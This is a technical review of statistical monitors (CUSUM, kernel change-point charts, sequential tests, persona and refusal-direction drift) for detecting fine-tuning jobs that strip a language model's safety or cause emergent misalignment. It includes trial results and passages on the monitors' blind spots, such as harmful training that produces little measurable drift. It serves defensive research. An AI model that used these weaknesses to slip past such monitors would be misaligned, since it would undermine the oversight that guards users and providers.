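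ADWIN (adaptive windowing) also works without labels. It keeps a window of recent values and considers every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. When the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part and reports a change. For values between 0 and 1, the original threshold is

√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ is the significance level. With 12 checkpoints split evenly and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 1.07. Two averages of numbers between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so ADWIN could never raise an alarm on such a job.

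Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022) point out in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* that ADWIN is also limited to changes in the mean of a single variable. One workaround is to run a separate copy of ADWIN for each variable and report a change when enough copies agree. Kalinke and colleagues cite a study in which such ensembles often beat detectors designed for many variables, but an ensemble would handle 12 observations no better than a single copy.

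Berruz Chungata and colleagues consider detectors based on performance more reliable than those based on the distribution of the data. They use distribution-based detectors because people who classify malware seldom know how accurate their classifiers currently are. Retraining when these detectors signalled drift kept the classifiers about as accurate as retraining at regular intervals, with fewer retrainings. A false alarm in malware classification leads to one unnecessary retraining, but a provider that stops a harmless fine-tuning job interrupts a paying customer's work.

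### Kernel charts

The charts described so far track one number per checkpoint. Kernel charts take whole vectors as observations and compare their distributions using the MMD. They do not need the densities f₀ and f₁, which nobody knows for hidden states.

**Scan B-statistic.** In *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2015) group a fixed number of the latest observations, such as 20, into a block. They compute the squared MMD between this block and each of several reference blocks, average the results, and divide by the standard deviation the average would have if there were no change. The chart raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold b. Like Shewhart's chart, it ignores everything before the current block.

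The average run length grows roughly as exp(b²/2), so raising the threshold b from 3 to 4 multiplies it by about 30. Li and colleagues also derive a full formula, so the threshold can be set without simulation. On real speech recordings, though, a version for data of fixed length had a theoretical threshold of 2.67 at the 5% level, while resampling the data gave 3.62. The theoretical threshold would have caused too many false alarms. Correcting it for skewness raised it to 3.68.

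Li and colleagues ran simulations on 20-dimensional data, with blocks of 20 and an average run length of 5,000. When the variance doubled in five of the 20 coordinates, the scan B-statistic took about 9 observations to raise an alarm and a chart based on Hotelling's T² took 25. For a shift in the mean, T² was faster, taking 2.5 observations against 4.2. When the distribution became a mixture with the same mean, the scan B-statistic took about 23 observations, and T² failed to detect the change within 50. For the hardest changes, Li and colleagues averaged the delay only over sequences in which their own method succeeded, which understates its delay. Wang (2024), in *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm*, confirmed the advantage over T² in ten dimensions and found that larger blocks lengthened the delay.

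**Kernel CUSUM.** Flynn and Yoo keep Page's running sum but replace the log-likelihood ratio with an estimate of the squared MMD from two new observations and two reference observations. They subtract a constant δ, which serves as the allowance, so the chart can detect any change whose squared MMD exceeds δ. In one example, a variance rose from 1 to 4. Ordinary CUSUM, given both distributions, raised an alarm after 12 observations, and the kernel version did so after 25.

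The method performs much better than its guarantees. With the settings that Flynn and Yoo use to illustrate their bounds, the threshold must be about 1,009 to guarantee an average run length of 5,000 observations. At that threshold, the delay is only guaranteed to stay below about 15,000 observations.

**Online kernel CUSUM.** A fixed block works badly just after a change. If only the last three of 20 observations come from the new distribution, the other 17 dilute them. In *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*, Wei and Xie (2022) therefore compute the scan B-statistic for every block size from 2 up to a window length w and use the largest value. They approximate the delay as b/(ρD), where D is the squared MMD between the old and new distributions and ρ is a constant that depends on the kernel and the reference data, so halving D doubles the delay. They prove that a window length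 proportional to the logarithm of the average run length performs almost as well as unlimited memory. In their experiments the window was 50 or 80 observations.

**MMD on exponential windows.** Kalinke and colleagues compare older and newer parts of the same stream, so they don't need a reference pool. To save memory, they store the past in buckets whose sizes are powers of two and test for a change only at the boundaries between buckets. The time per observation grows with the square of log t.

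**Adaptive forgetting.** In September 2026, Jiang and Bodenham proposed a kernel version of the EWMA chart that adjusts how much weight it gives to old data. It compares each new observation with a weighted average of past ones. If they differ a lot, it reduces the weight on old data, and if they agree, it keeps that weight high. The chart raises an alarm when the squared length of the weighted average, in the kernel's feature space, leaves a band around its usual value.

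After a short calibration period of 50 observations, their method took about 13 observations to detect a fall in variance from 1 to 0.3, while MMD on exponential windows took 671. A rival kernel detector was faster at detecting a shift in the mean, taking 4 observations while theirs took 9.

| Method | Theory on false alarms | Theory on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Scan B-statistic (Li and colleagues) | Approximation to the average run length | Rough order of magnitude, otherwise simulation |
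| Kernel CUSUM (Flynn and Yoo) | Lower bound on the average run length | Upper bound on the worst case |
| Online kernel CUSUM (Wei and Xie) | Approximation to the average run length | Approximation, b/(ρD) |
| Exponential windows (Kalinke and colleagues) | Significance level of each test | Measured in experiments |
| Adaptive forgetting (Jiang and Bodenham) | Limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, if the forgetting weights are set in advance | Measured in simulations |

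The adaptive method itself does not meet the condition in the last row, because it sets its weights from the data. Jiang and Bodenham use their theory as a guide and choose the limits by simulation.

### How fine-tuning breaks the assumptions

Schreiber and Goldstein's runs had eight checkpoints each, which is too few for a kernel chart. In one run, a DeepSeek base model still behaved normally at step 36 of 40, so a chart would have had almost no data from after the change. Kernel charts are designed for far longer streams. Jiang and Bodenham gave each method 250 observations for calibration in their main simulations, and Wei and Xie used a reference pool of 2,500.

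Some thresholds can't be reached in a short job. After 12 observations, Kalinke and colleagues' method has one bucket of eight and one of four. With a Gaussian kernel and a 5% level, the threshold for the MMD between them is 2.11, before any correction for repeated testing, but the MMD can't exceed 1.41. Jiang and Bodenham's theoretical limit has the same problem when the weights are nearly equal. For roughly the first hundred observations, it requires a deviation larger than 1, but the statistic always lies between 0 and 1.

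It seems better to reduce each checkpoint to one number, such as its MMD from harmless jobs at the same step, and plot it on an ordinary control chart. Counting each of 115 probe prompts as an observation would lengthen the stream, but vectors from one checkpoint are not independent, so a kernel chart would count a single shift as 115 confirmations.

**Drift from the first update.** Change-point theory assumes a quiet period before the change, but a fine-tuning job has none, because even harmless training moves the hidden states from the start.

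**Dependent checkpoints.** Each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, so a job that has drifted unusually far at step 100 will probably still be unusual at step 110. CUSUM adds this persistent difference to its total again at each checkpoint.

Dependence between checkpoints can greatly change the false-alarm rate. If the standardised drift z of harmless jobs were independent from checkpoint to checkpoint, the CUSUM chart from the table (k = 0.5, h = 4) would raise an alarm on under 4% of them over 12 checkpoints. If instead each harmless job kept the same z throughout, its sum after 12 checkpoints would be 12(z − 0.5), which exceeds 4 whenever z is above 0.83. About 20% of harmless jobs would have a value that high. With a three-sigma Shewhart chart, the share of harmless jobs that set off an alarm would instead fall from 1.6% to 0.1%, because repeating the same value gives no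 new chances to cross the limit. Real jobs lie somewhere between these extremes, so CUSUM's advantage in the worked example depends partly on how independent the five values were.

Dependence between observations is already a known problem in applying CUSUM to language models. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a CUSUM chart to the tokens that a model generates, and notes that its formal limit on false alarms may not hold because the scores are autocorrelated. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the word "shaped" for the same reason, and presents its threshold as an empirical setting with no guarantee. Wei and Xie can extend their result on delay to weakly dependent data, but only if the observations after the change have stable statistical properties, so the extension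 does not cover drift that keeps growing.

### A reference path and a reset

The provider can account for drift that begins at the start of training by comparing each checkpoint with harmless jobs at the same step, as zₜ does. The harmless jobs' averages and standard deviations at each step form a reference path, and the chart tracks departures from it. Because drift also depends on the training settings, the provider would need either separate paths for different settings or a way to match jobs by something other than step number.

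When checkpoints are dependent, the provider can instead set the threshold by running the entire chart on each harmless job in the reference, recording the job's highest value of Sₜ, and choosing a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. This allows for any amount of dependence between checkpoints because it compares whole jobs. The jobs used to set the threshold should be different from those used to calculate the averages and standard deviations. Otherwise the reference jobs will look slightly more typical than a new harmless job would.

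The sum should reset to zero when a new job starts, or one customer's drift would count against the next customer. An exception is when a customer fine-tunes a model they have already fine-tuned, as Microsoft's service allows. The provider should then carry the sum forward and keep measuring drift from the original aligned model, because several jobs in a row could each stay below the threshold while together moving the model far from it.

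*SafeAnchor* (2026) takes a similar approach to a model adapted to one field after another, but monitors behaviour instead of hidden states. After each adaptation, it measures how often the model refuses 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen more than a set fraction below the original rate, it runs 200 steps of repair training. Because each comparison uses the original rate, small losses from successive adaptations add up towards the threshold, but the method checks only at the end of each adaptation.

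### Sequential tests with a tolerance

The behavioural test by Richter and colleagues, with its tolerance ε for acceptable change, is also a sequential test. An auditor can check the result after every batch of prompts and stop at any time without raising the false positive rate above the chosen level.

The method works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the two models differ by no more than ε. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, both models produce an answer, a scoring tool rates the answers' toxicity as b and b′, and the wealth is multiplied by

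(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart. If the null hypothesis is true, the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most ε. The average multiplier is then at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality says that under these conditions the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor therefore raises an alarm at 20 for a 5% significance level.

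Suppose φ(b) − φ(b′) were 0.1 for every prompt. The wealth would reach 20 after 33 prompts with the strictest tolerance that Richter and colleagues used, 0.0038, and after 156 prompts with the loosest, 0.076. With any tolerance above about 0.095, the wealth would shrink and the test would not raise an alarm.

One experiment applied the test to ten checkpoints from each of three models fine-tuned to remove their safety training. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama-3 checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When each original model was compared with itself, the false positive rate per test stayed below 5%. With a tolerance, the rate went above 5% for one fine-tuned model at two settings, with 3 false alarms in 24 tests. This could be due to chance or an error in estimating the true distance.

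Richter and colleagues test one finished model at a time, so a provider that started a new test at each of 12 checkpoints would again have 12 chances of a false alarm. But their argument also seems to cover a single test that runs through the whole job. If the provider draws fresh prompts at each checkpoint and carries the wealth forward, the average multiplier stays at or below 1 as long as every checkpoint is within the tolerance. Dependence between checkpoints doesn't affect this bound because the randomness comes from the prompts, so the bound would no longer be guaranteed if the provider reused a fixed set of prompts.

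The test could also be adapted to hidden states. It only needs a score between 0 and 1 for each prompt, which a provider could get without generating answers by rescaling the hidden state's position along a direction associated with refusal. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that there is a lack of good scoring tools for behaviours such as deception. Using hidden states would avoid this limitation, but only if somebody first found a direction that tracked the behaviour.

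A late change remains difficult to detect quickly because the wealth tends to fall while the model is safely within the tolerance, and it has to recover before it can reach 20. A floor under the wealth, like the one in CUSUM, would shorten the delay. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding* uses such a floor and notes that the simple limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm then no longer applies.

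### Trials on language models

No published study appears to have run a control chart on the hidden states of a fine-tuning job. The two CUSUM monitors for language models track text generation, where a single answer can contain thousands of tokens, and both are designed to correct failing chains of reasoning. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding* found no significant gain in accuracy on 100 problems. The "CUSUM-shaped" monitor modestly improved a small model's score on one set of mathematics problems but not on another.

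The closest work on fine-tuning is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which reduces the drift at each checkpoint to seven numbers and uses regression on them to predict the rate of misaligned answers. It counts errors per checkpoint, as a Shewhart chart would. A provider could feed the predictions into a CUSUM, but it is unknown whether this would catch misalignment sooner or mainly accumulate the lasting peculiarities of harmless jobs.

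## Laboratory measurements of hidden states during harmful and harmless fine-tuning

The tests and charts described so far need a drift statistic that is larger for dangerous jobs than for harmless ones. Several laboratories have fine-tuned models until their alignment weakened and measured how their hidden states changed. Most of them wanted to explain or prevent the loss of alignment rather than detect it, but their measurements distinguish the changes that accompany it from those that accompany any training.

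### The size of the drift

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) introduced the idea that drift might cause alignment loss. They trained Llama-2-7B to give safe answers to malicious questions, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly sentiment labelling and the rest harmful. They ran the questions and answers from the safety training through the model before and after this fine-tuning, and measured drift as the straight-line distance between the two sets of outputs from the attention layers (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens).

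Drift and harm both grew with the share of harmful examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of 500 new malicious instructions after fine-tuning on clean data, and to 60.0% when 20% of the examples were harmful. In a run with 10% harmful examples, drift began to rise at about step 1,000 of 4,000, and the loss on alignment data began to rise at about step 1,500. If drift generally rises first, it would give a provider an early warning, but one run is weak evidence that it does.

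Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model that had not gone through the safety stage. Its share of unsafe answers rose much more than the aligned copy's, from 34.2% to 79.2%, but its hidden states drifted less. The same amount of drift can therefore accompany different increases in unsafe answers in different models, so a provider would need a separate benign reference for each base model it offers.

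They conjecture that drift disrupts the information the model needs to recognise a malicious question. To test this, they changed the safety stage so that the model had to keep giving safe answers while they perturbed its hidden states in the most damaging direction. After fine-tuning with 10% harmful examples, this model had drifted less than the ordinary one and gave unsafe answers 48.2% of the time, compared with 55.2%. But the gap was almost as wide, at 6.2 points, when the fine-tuning data were clean, so the new safety stage may simply have produced a safer model that also happened to drift less.

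### Movement of the weights towards danger

A distance ignores where the model is going. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured direction instead, and did so in the weights. They fine-tuned a copy of a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted the original weights from the result, which gave them a "danger" direction V. Training another copy to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones gave a safety direction. For a new job, with weights θ₀ at the start and θₜ at step t, the movement along V is

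p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩ / ‖V‖

Adding increasing multiples of the danger direction to the original weights made the model steadily less safe, so the direction affects behaviour.

Training Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a harmless public dataset like Alpaca, moved the weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The model's safety score, which a second model assigned to its answers, fell from about 5 to below 1.

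The score fell by only about one point as movement along the danger direction went from 0 to 6, then by more than three points as the movement slowed. A control chart on this statistic would show the fastest change while the model was still fairly safe, and most of the safety loss would occur within a narrow range of further drift. This is a reason to set the alarm to trigger early, but the pattern isn't universal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost safety more evenly when Wang and colleagues trained it on Alpaca.

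The danger direction came from supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training as the Dolly job, while the safety direction came from preference training. Any supervised job might therefore move towards the danger direction simply because it is supervised. A second experiment partly addresses this possible confound. The team scored each Dolly example by how far a single update on it would push the weights towards danger, then trained separate models on 1,000 examples from each of five score levels. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 68.4% of harmful requests after training on the highest-scoring group and to 3.8% after training on the lowest, though the rates in between did not rise consistently with score. All five models had supervised training on examples from the same dataset, so the direction must carry some information about harm.

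Changing a layer's matrix by ΔW adds ΔWx to its output for an input x. The weight change therefore affects hidden states only on inputs that ΔW acts on, and a set of probe prompts can miss it. A provider already has the weights, so it could compute p(t) without running any prompts, though it would first have to build the danger direction for each base model.

### Three measurements of the refusal region

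Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that strengthening one direction in a model's hidden states makes the model refuse, while removing that direction makes it comply. *RefusalGuard* extends this to a region spanned by several directions (four for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The columns of a matrix B₀ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.

The first measurement is movement away from the region. For a harmful prompt with hidden state h, the statistic is the cosine of the angle between h and B₀B₀ᵀh, the part of h that lies in the region. It equals 1 when h lies entirely inside the region.

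Training may also turn the region itself. To measure this, *RefusalGuard* extracts a new matrix Bₜ from the checkpoint and computes

Drift(B₀, Bₜ) = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖₊

where k is the number of directions and ‖·‖₊ stands for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Here the singular values are the cosines of the angles between the old region and the new one, so the drift is 1 minus their average. With two directions, one fixed and one turned by 60 degrees, the cosines are 1 and 0.5 and the drift is 0.25.

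The third statistic, interference, is based on Δh, the estimated change that the next update on the customer's task would make to a harmful prompt's hidden state. Interference is the share of Δh's length that falls inside the region, ‖B₀B₀ᵀΔh‖ / ‖Δh‖. A change in a random direction would give about √(4/4,096), or 0.03.

One run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these values:

| Step | Cosine with the region | Rotation | Interference | Harmful requests answered |
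|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

Across the six checkpoints, rotation and the share of harmful requests answered have a correlation of 0.99, which *RefusalGuard* takes as a sign of tight coupling between drift and safety failures. But the step number has the same correlation with that share. Because all three rise together in a single run, the correlation can't show whether rotation itself matters.

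The run probably also used a different training method than a hosted job would. The last row matches the paper's results for representation fine-tuning, which freezes the weights and learns edits to the hidden states. The paper describes the same trends under LoRA after training on ten harmful examples.

Estimation error is another concern. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) re-estimated single refusal directions from resampled prompts, with no training in between. The cosines between the estimates mostly stayed above 0.9, but were between 0.7 and 0.8 in some early and middle layers of fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models. For a single direction, the rotation formula reduces to 1 minus the cosine, so in those layers resampling alone would produce a measured rotation of 0.2 to 0.3, close to the whole effect in the table. Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint should remove much of this noise.

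### Rotation during harmless training

The refusal direction also rotates when the training data are harmless. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, on a mixture of logic problems and general dialogue, and re-estimated the direction during training. In all three models, the direction rotated most sharply during the first of ten epochs, and it rotated strongly in the later layers.

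An alarm on a harmless job may be correct, since harmless data can weaken refusals too. *RefusalGuard* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on medical exam questions, and the model then answered 33% to 38% of harmful requests, depending on the test set. Training on general instructions had about the same effect. A provider would want to catch both jobs, so it needs to compare jobs that remove a model's refusals with jobs that preserve them. There is little evidence for this comparison, because *RefusalGuard* doesn't report the geometry of hidden states for its harmless jobs.

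### Directions for character traits

A refusal direction may not detect emergent misalignment, which appears in answers to innocent questions that the model has no reason to refuse. Researchers instead use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the model's average hidden state when it displays a trait, such as malice, minus its average when it doesn't. The vector comes from the original model, so a provider could compute it before any customer submits a fine-tuning job.

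*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning and projected the difference onto an "evil" vector. Models that shifted further along this vector consistently expressed the trait more strongly. Training on answers written in the voice of an evil character produced a larger shift and a nastier model than training on plain bad advice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses the same idea in its monitor, which projects the average hidden state of 115 neutral prompts onto several trait directions.

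Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran a stricter comparison, because each of their harmful jobs had a harmless twin. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code or on secure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Their persona direction was the difference between average hidden states on misaligned and aligned answers. For the instruction-tuned model, they found:

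| Job | Misaligned answers | Cosine of drift with persona direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| LoRA, insecure code | 3.4% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, secure code | 0.1% | about 0 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | 0.3% | −0.07 |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | 0.2% | −0.07 |

Only the job that misaligned the model moved it towards the persona. Other measures did not distinguish that job. All four jobs moved the model back towards its state before instruction tuning to nearly the same degree, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80. The refusal direction ranked the LoRA jobs in the wrong order, since training on secure code moved the model about twice as far along it as training on insecure code did.

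Total distance, the length of the mean shift in hidden states, was an even worse indicator of misalignment. On insecure code, full fine-tuning moved the hidden states by 154 units but produced almost no misaligned answers, while the smallest LoRA job (r = 1) moved them by 88 units and produced 10.4% misaligned answers. A provider that ranked these two jobs by distance would have stopped the full fine-tuning job instead of the LoRA job.

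The persona direction also has weaknesses. Drake and Eberstadt derived it from models that insecure code had already misaligned, and first measured drift on the same answers they had used to derive it. When they switched to independent prompts, every job on the instruction-tuned model shifted the hidden states away from the persona. The cosine was no longer positive for insecure-code LoRA, although the ordering held because LoRA still caused a smaller shift away than full fine-tuning did. A provider therefore couldn't use a positive cosine as an alarm, and would again need a benign reference from the same training method. In one of five LoRA runs, the hidden states shifted towards the persona even though the model still gave only 0.12% misaligned answers, no more than its harmless counterpart.

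A single direction does not cover every kind of bad data. Drake and Eberstadt derived separate directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for the uneven spread of hidden states, the cosine between the code and medical directions was 0.27, and no other pair exceeded 0.12. A monitor built on the insecure-code direction might detect little drift in a job that trains a model to give reckless financial advice.

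### Drift from learning facts

Learning facts unrelated to safety can also move a model's hidden states a long way. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model which countries 10,000 invented places are in. Some models learned names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others learned random identifiers. To see how this affected existing knowledge, they measured drift on real places outside the training data, as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between layer 14 hidden states before and after fine-tuning.

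In every condition, drift rose to about 5% within the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. It stayed there with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with realistic names. The model trained on realistic names also forgot more of the real places it had known, and its accuracy on them fell by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 points with random identifiers. A third model learned the realistic names under self-distillation, a penalty that keeps a model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. Its drift also stopped near 5%.

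The extra drift did signal damage, but to the model's knowledge of geography rather than to its safety. A firm that teaches a model its product names could well produce more drift than one that teaches it numeric product codes, even if the two models were equally safe. The first 5% is easier to handle because it appeared in every condition, so a benign reference path would account for it.

The measured drift probably depends on the choice of probe prompts. Kaplan and colleagues measured drift on names that resembled the training data, and attributed it to new facts disturbing whatever the model stores nearby. Hidden states should therefore drift less on probe prompts far from the customer's subject. But a provider would have to choose those prompts without knowing the subject in advance, or choose new ones for each job and lose a common reference for comparing jobs.

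Harmless and harmful data can look alike from the first update. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calculated how strongly one update would push a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary chat. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code presented as teaching material, but a provider has no matching harmless version of a customer's file to compare it with.

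### Correlation, cause and necessity

Some of these teams also tested for causation by constraining the hidden states during training. *RefusalGuard* adds a penalty for movement inside the refusal region. As the penalty's weight increased, rotation fell from 0.31 to 0.05 and the share of harmful requests answered fell from 41% to 7%, while the score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.749. Du and colleagues penalised changes along the refusal direction, which also reduced rotation and made the models safer, though strong penalties hurt task performance. Nadaf removed a persona subspace from the hidden states throughout training on bad data, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

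These experiments make it likely that movement in the chosen directions contributed to the harm in those runs. They share a weakness, because a constraint on hidden states can stop a model from learning its training data at all. Under Nadaf's constraint, the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour in the training data.

A monitor depends on a stronger claim, that a model can't lose its alignment without drifting in a way the monitor would register. In one narrow sense some drift is unavoidable. If a LoRA job leaves the final output matrix alone and the model switches from "I'm sorry" to "Sure" on some harmful request, the last hidden state for that request must have changed. The change can be small, however. If the model preferred "I'm sorry" by a margin m, and u₁ and u₂ are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens, then, leaving aside the final rescaling, the hidden state needs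 to move only

m / ‖u₁ − u₂‖

in the right direction. And, as with a backdoor, the request may not be among the probe prompts, in which case nothing forces the provider's statistics to move with it.

Correlations from ordinary runs, however strong, can't show that drift is necessary for harm. That requires searching for harm without drift and failing to find it. Training in the runs described here followed whatever route lowered the loss fastest, with no reward for limiting drift, so harmful runs with little drift would be rare in this sample even if they were easy to produce on purpose. An adaptive customer would choose data to produce such runs. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, it became more misaligned, which hints that other routes to harm exist.

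## A trial of a monitor that runs during training

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses drift to raise an alarm while a model is training. Huy Nghiem and colleagues at the University of Maryland fine-tuned small open models on harmful and harmless data, read their hidden states every ten training steps, and compared each alarm with the model's behaviour at the same step. This is the published test closest to what a provider would do, but it covers only emergent misalignment, not the loss of refusals.

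### Seven directions and 115 prompts

The method starts with seven directions in the original model's hidden states, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the team wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite. For example, one harmlessness prompt tells the model that it is safe and responsible, and its counterpart tells it that it has no safety constraints.

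The team paired each system prompt with 30 varied questions and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the input, which gave 150 vectors for the trait and 150 against it. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. All seven directions come from a single layer, the one where adding them to the model's hidden states changed its answers most.

Then the fine-tuning job begins. At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 fixed probe prompts without answering them. There are 25 prompts each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 that put pressure on the model, for instance by insisting that it agree with the user. The team averages the 115 hidden states at the last token into one vector h̄ₖ and computes the drift along each trait direction d:

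(h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d / ‖h̄₀‖

where h̄₀ is the same average before training. The division makes models comparable, because h̄₀ is about 80 times longer in Gemma 2 9B than in Mistral 7B. In Mistral its length is 4.7, so if training lowered the projection onto the harmlessness direction by 0.5, the drift on that trait would be −0.11. The seven numbers are projections of the mean shift, so they share its blind spot for movements that cancel out across prompts.

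### From drift to a predicted rate of misalignment

To turn the seven numbers into an alarm, Nghiem and colleagues trained a separate regressor for each model to predict the share of misaligned answers. To measure the true share, they asked the model 72 questions from the original study of emergent misalignment at every checkpoint, and GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They discarded code, refusals and answers with a coherence score below 50, and counted the others as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. A checkpoint is "dangerous" if more than 6% of the remaining answers are misaligned, and the alarm goes off when the predicted share exceeds 6%.

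These labels are noisy near the threshold. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers is labeled safe, and one with five is labeled dangerous. A model with a true misalignment rate of 4% would give five or more misaligned answers, and so be labeled dangerous, about 16% of the time.

The team chose the 6% line using only the calibration data, the runs on which they trained the regressors. A 5% line scored slightly better on their chosen measure, but with it the monitor missed 16.0% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 8.4% at 6%.

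The main regressor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts checkpoints into groups using a series of cut-offs, such as whether harmlessness has fallen by more than 0.1, and predicts for each checkpoint the average misalignment rate of the calibration checkpoints in its group. A forest therefore can't predict a rate higher than the highest in its calibration data.

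### The runs

The four main models were Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The team fine-tuned each with LoRA on 1,000 examples for two epochs, saved 13 checkpoints per run, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

The trial used four datasets for calibration. Three came from research on misalignment: insecure code, bad medical advice, and "jailbroken" answers written by another model that had been instructed to comply with any request. The fourth, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems and was meant as a harmless control. The four datasets gave 48 runs and 624 checkpoints in total.

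The trial held out three other datasets for testing: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences. These produced 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. All 24 runs on bad advice crossed the 6% line at some point, and none of the 12 runs on number sequences did. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 95 came from the early part of runs that later became dangerous, so the monitor had to do more than distinguish advice from numbers. But the 468 checkpoints come from only 12 combinations of model and dataset, and both dangerous test sets resemble the bad medical advice used for calibration.

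### Results by detector

The seven-trait monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. Since labels close to 6% are noisy, errors this rare suggest that most checkpoints were well clear of the line. The team gave several other scores the same treatment, training a regressor on each one for each model:

| Score | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
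|---|---:|---:|
| Seven traits | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| "Evil" persona vector | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) |
| Seven main components of drift | 39 (18.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Main axis of trait drift | 41 (18.9%) | 12 (4.8%) |
| Length of the mean shift | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Training loss | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) |

The training loss did badly, as expected. The length of the mean shift produced the same number of false alarms as the seven traits but missed 13 times as many dangerous checkpoints. Over half of its misses came from Llama trained on subtly wrong advice.

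The "seven main components" are the directions in which hidden states moved most during the calibration runs. They use the same number of values as the trait monitor, but the team found them from the data instead of choosing them for their meaning. A set of 256 features, learned by a small network called a sparse autoencoder, did even worse and missed 31.8%. Choosing directions for their meaning seems to help more than taking many measurements.

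An earlier version of the study, which drew the danger line at 5%, tested this more directly. It replaced the alignment traits with seven unrelated concepts, such as verbosity, formality and humour, and then with seven random directions. The monitor missed 32.7% of dangerous checkpoints with the unrelated concepts and 37.4% with the random directions, compared with 2.2% with the alignment traits. The type of regressor also mattered, as a linear regressor on the seven alignment traits missed 18.4% and wrongly flagged 22.9%.

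### What the traits contribute

The drifts in the seven traits are far from independent. Across the final checkpoints of the 48 calibration runs, a single axis accounts for 78.6% of their variance. This is partly because the trait directions overlap. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced each drift with a random one of equal length, the main axis still accounted for 54.5% of the variance at the 95th percentile.

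A run's position on the main axis isn't enough to show whether it is dangerous. Two Llama runs both ended at about 0.49, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtly wrong advice did so 29.2% of the time. The runs differed in how the drift was spread over the individual traits, which is the information the forest uses.

The team removed traits from the original seven one at a time, using only the calibration data to decide which to drop. The monitor performed almost as well with three traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility), and with honesty alone it missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. But a different set of three, chosen because it had the best worst-case ranking on the calibration data, missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. A provider choosing traits on calibration data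 could have picked either set. The rankings of the traits by importance also had almost no correlation between Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

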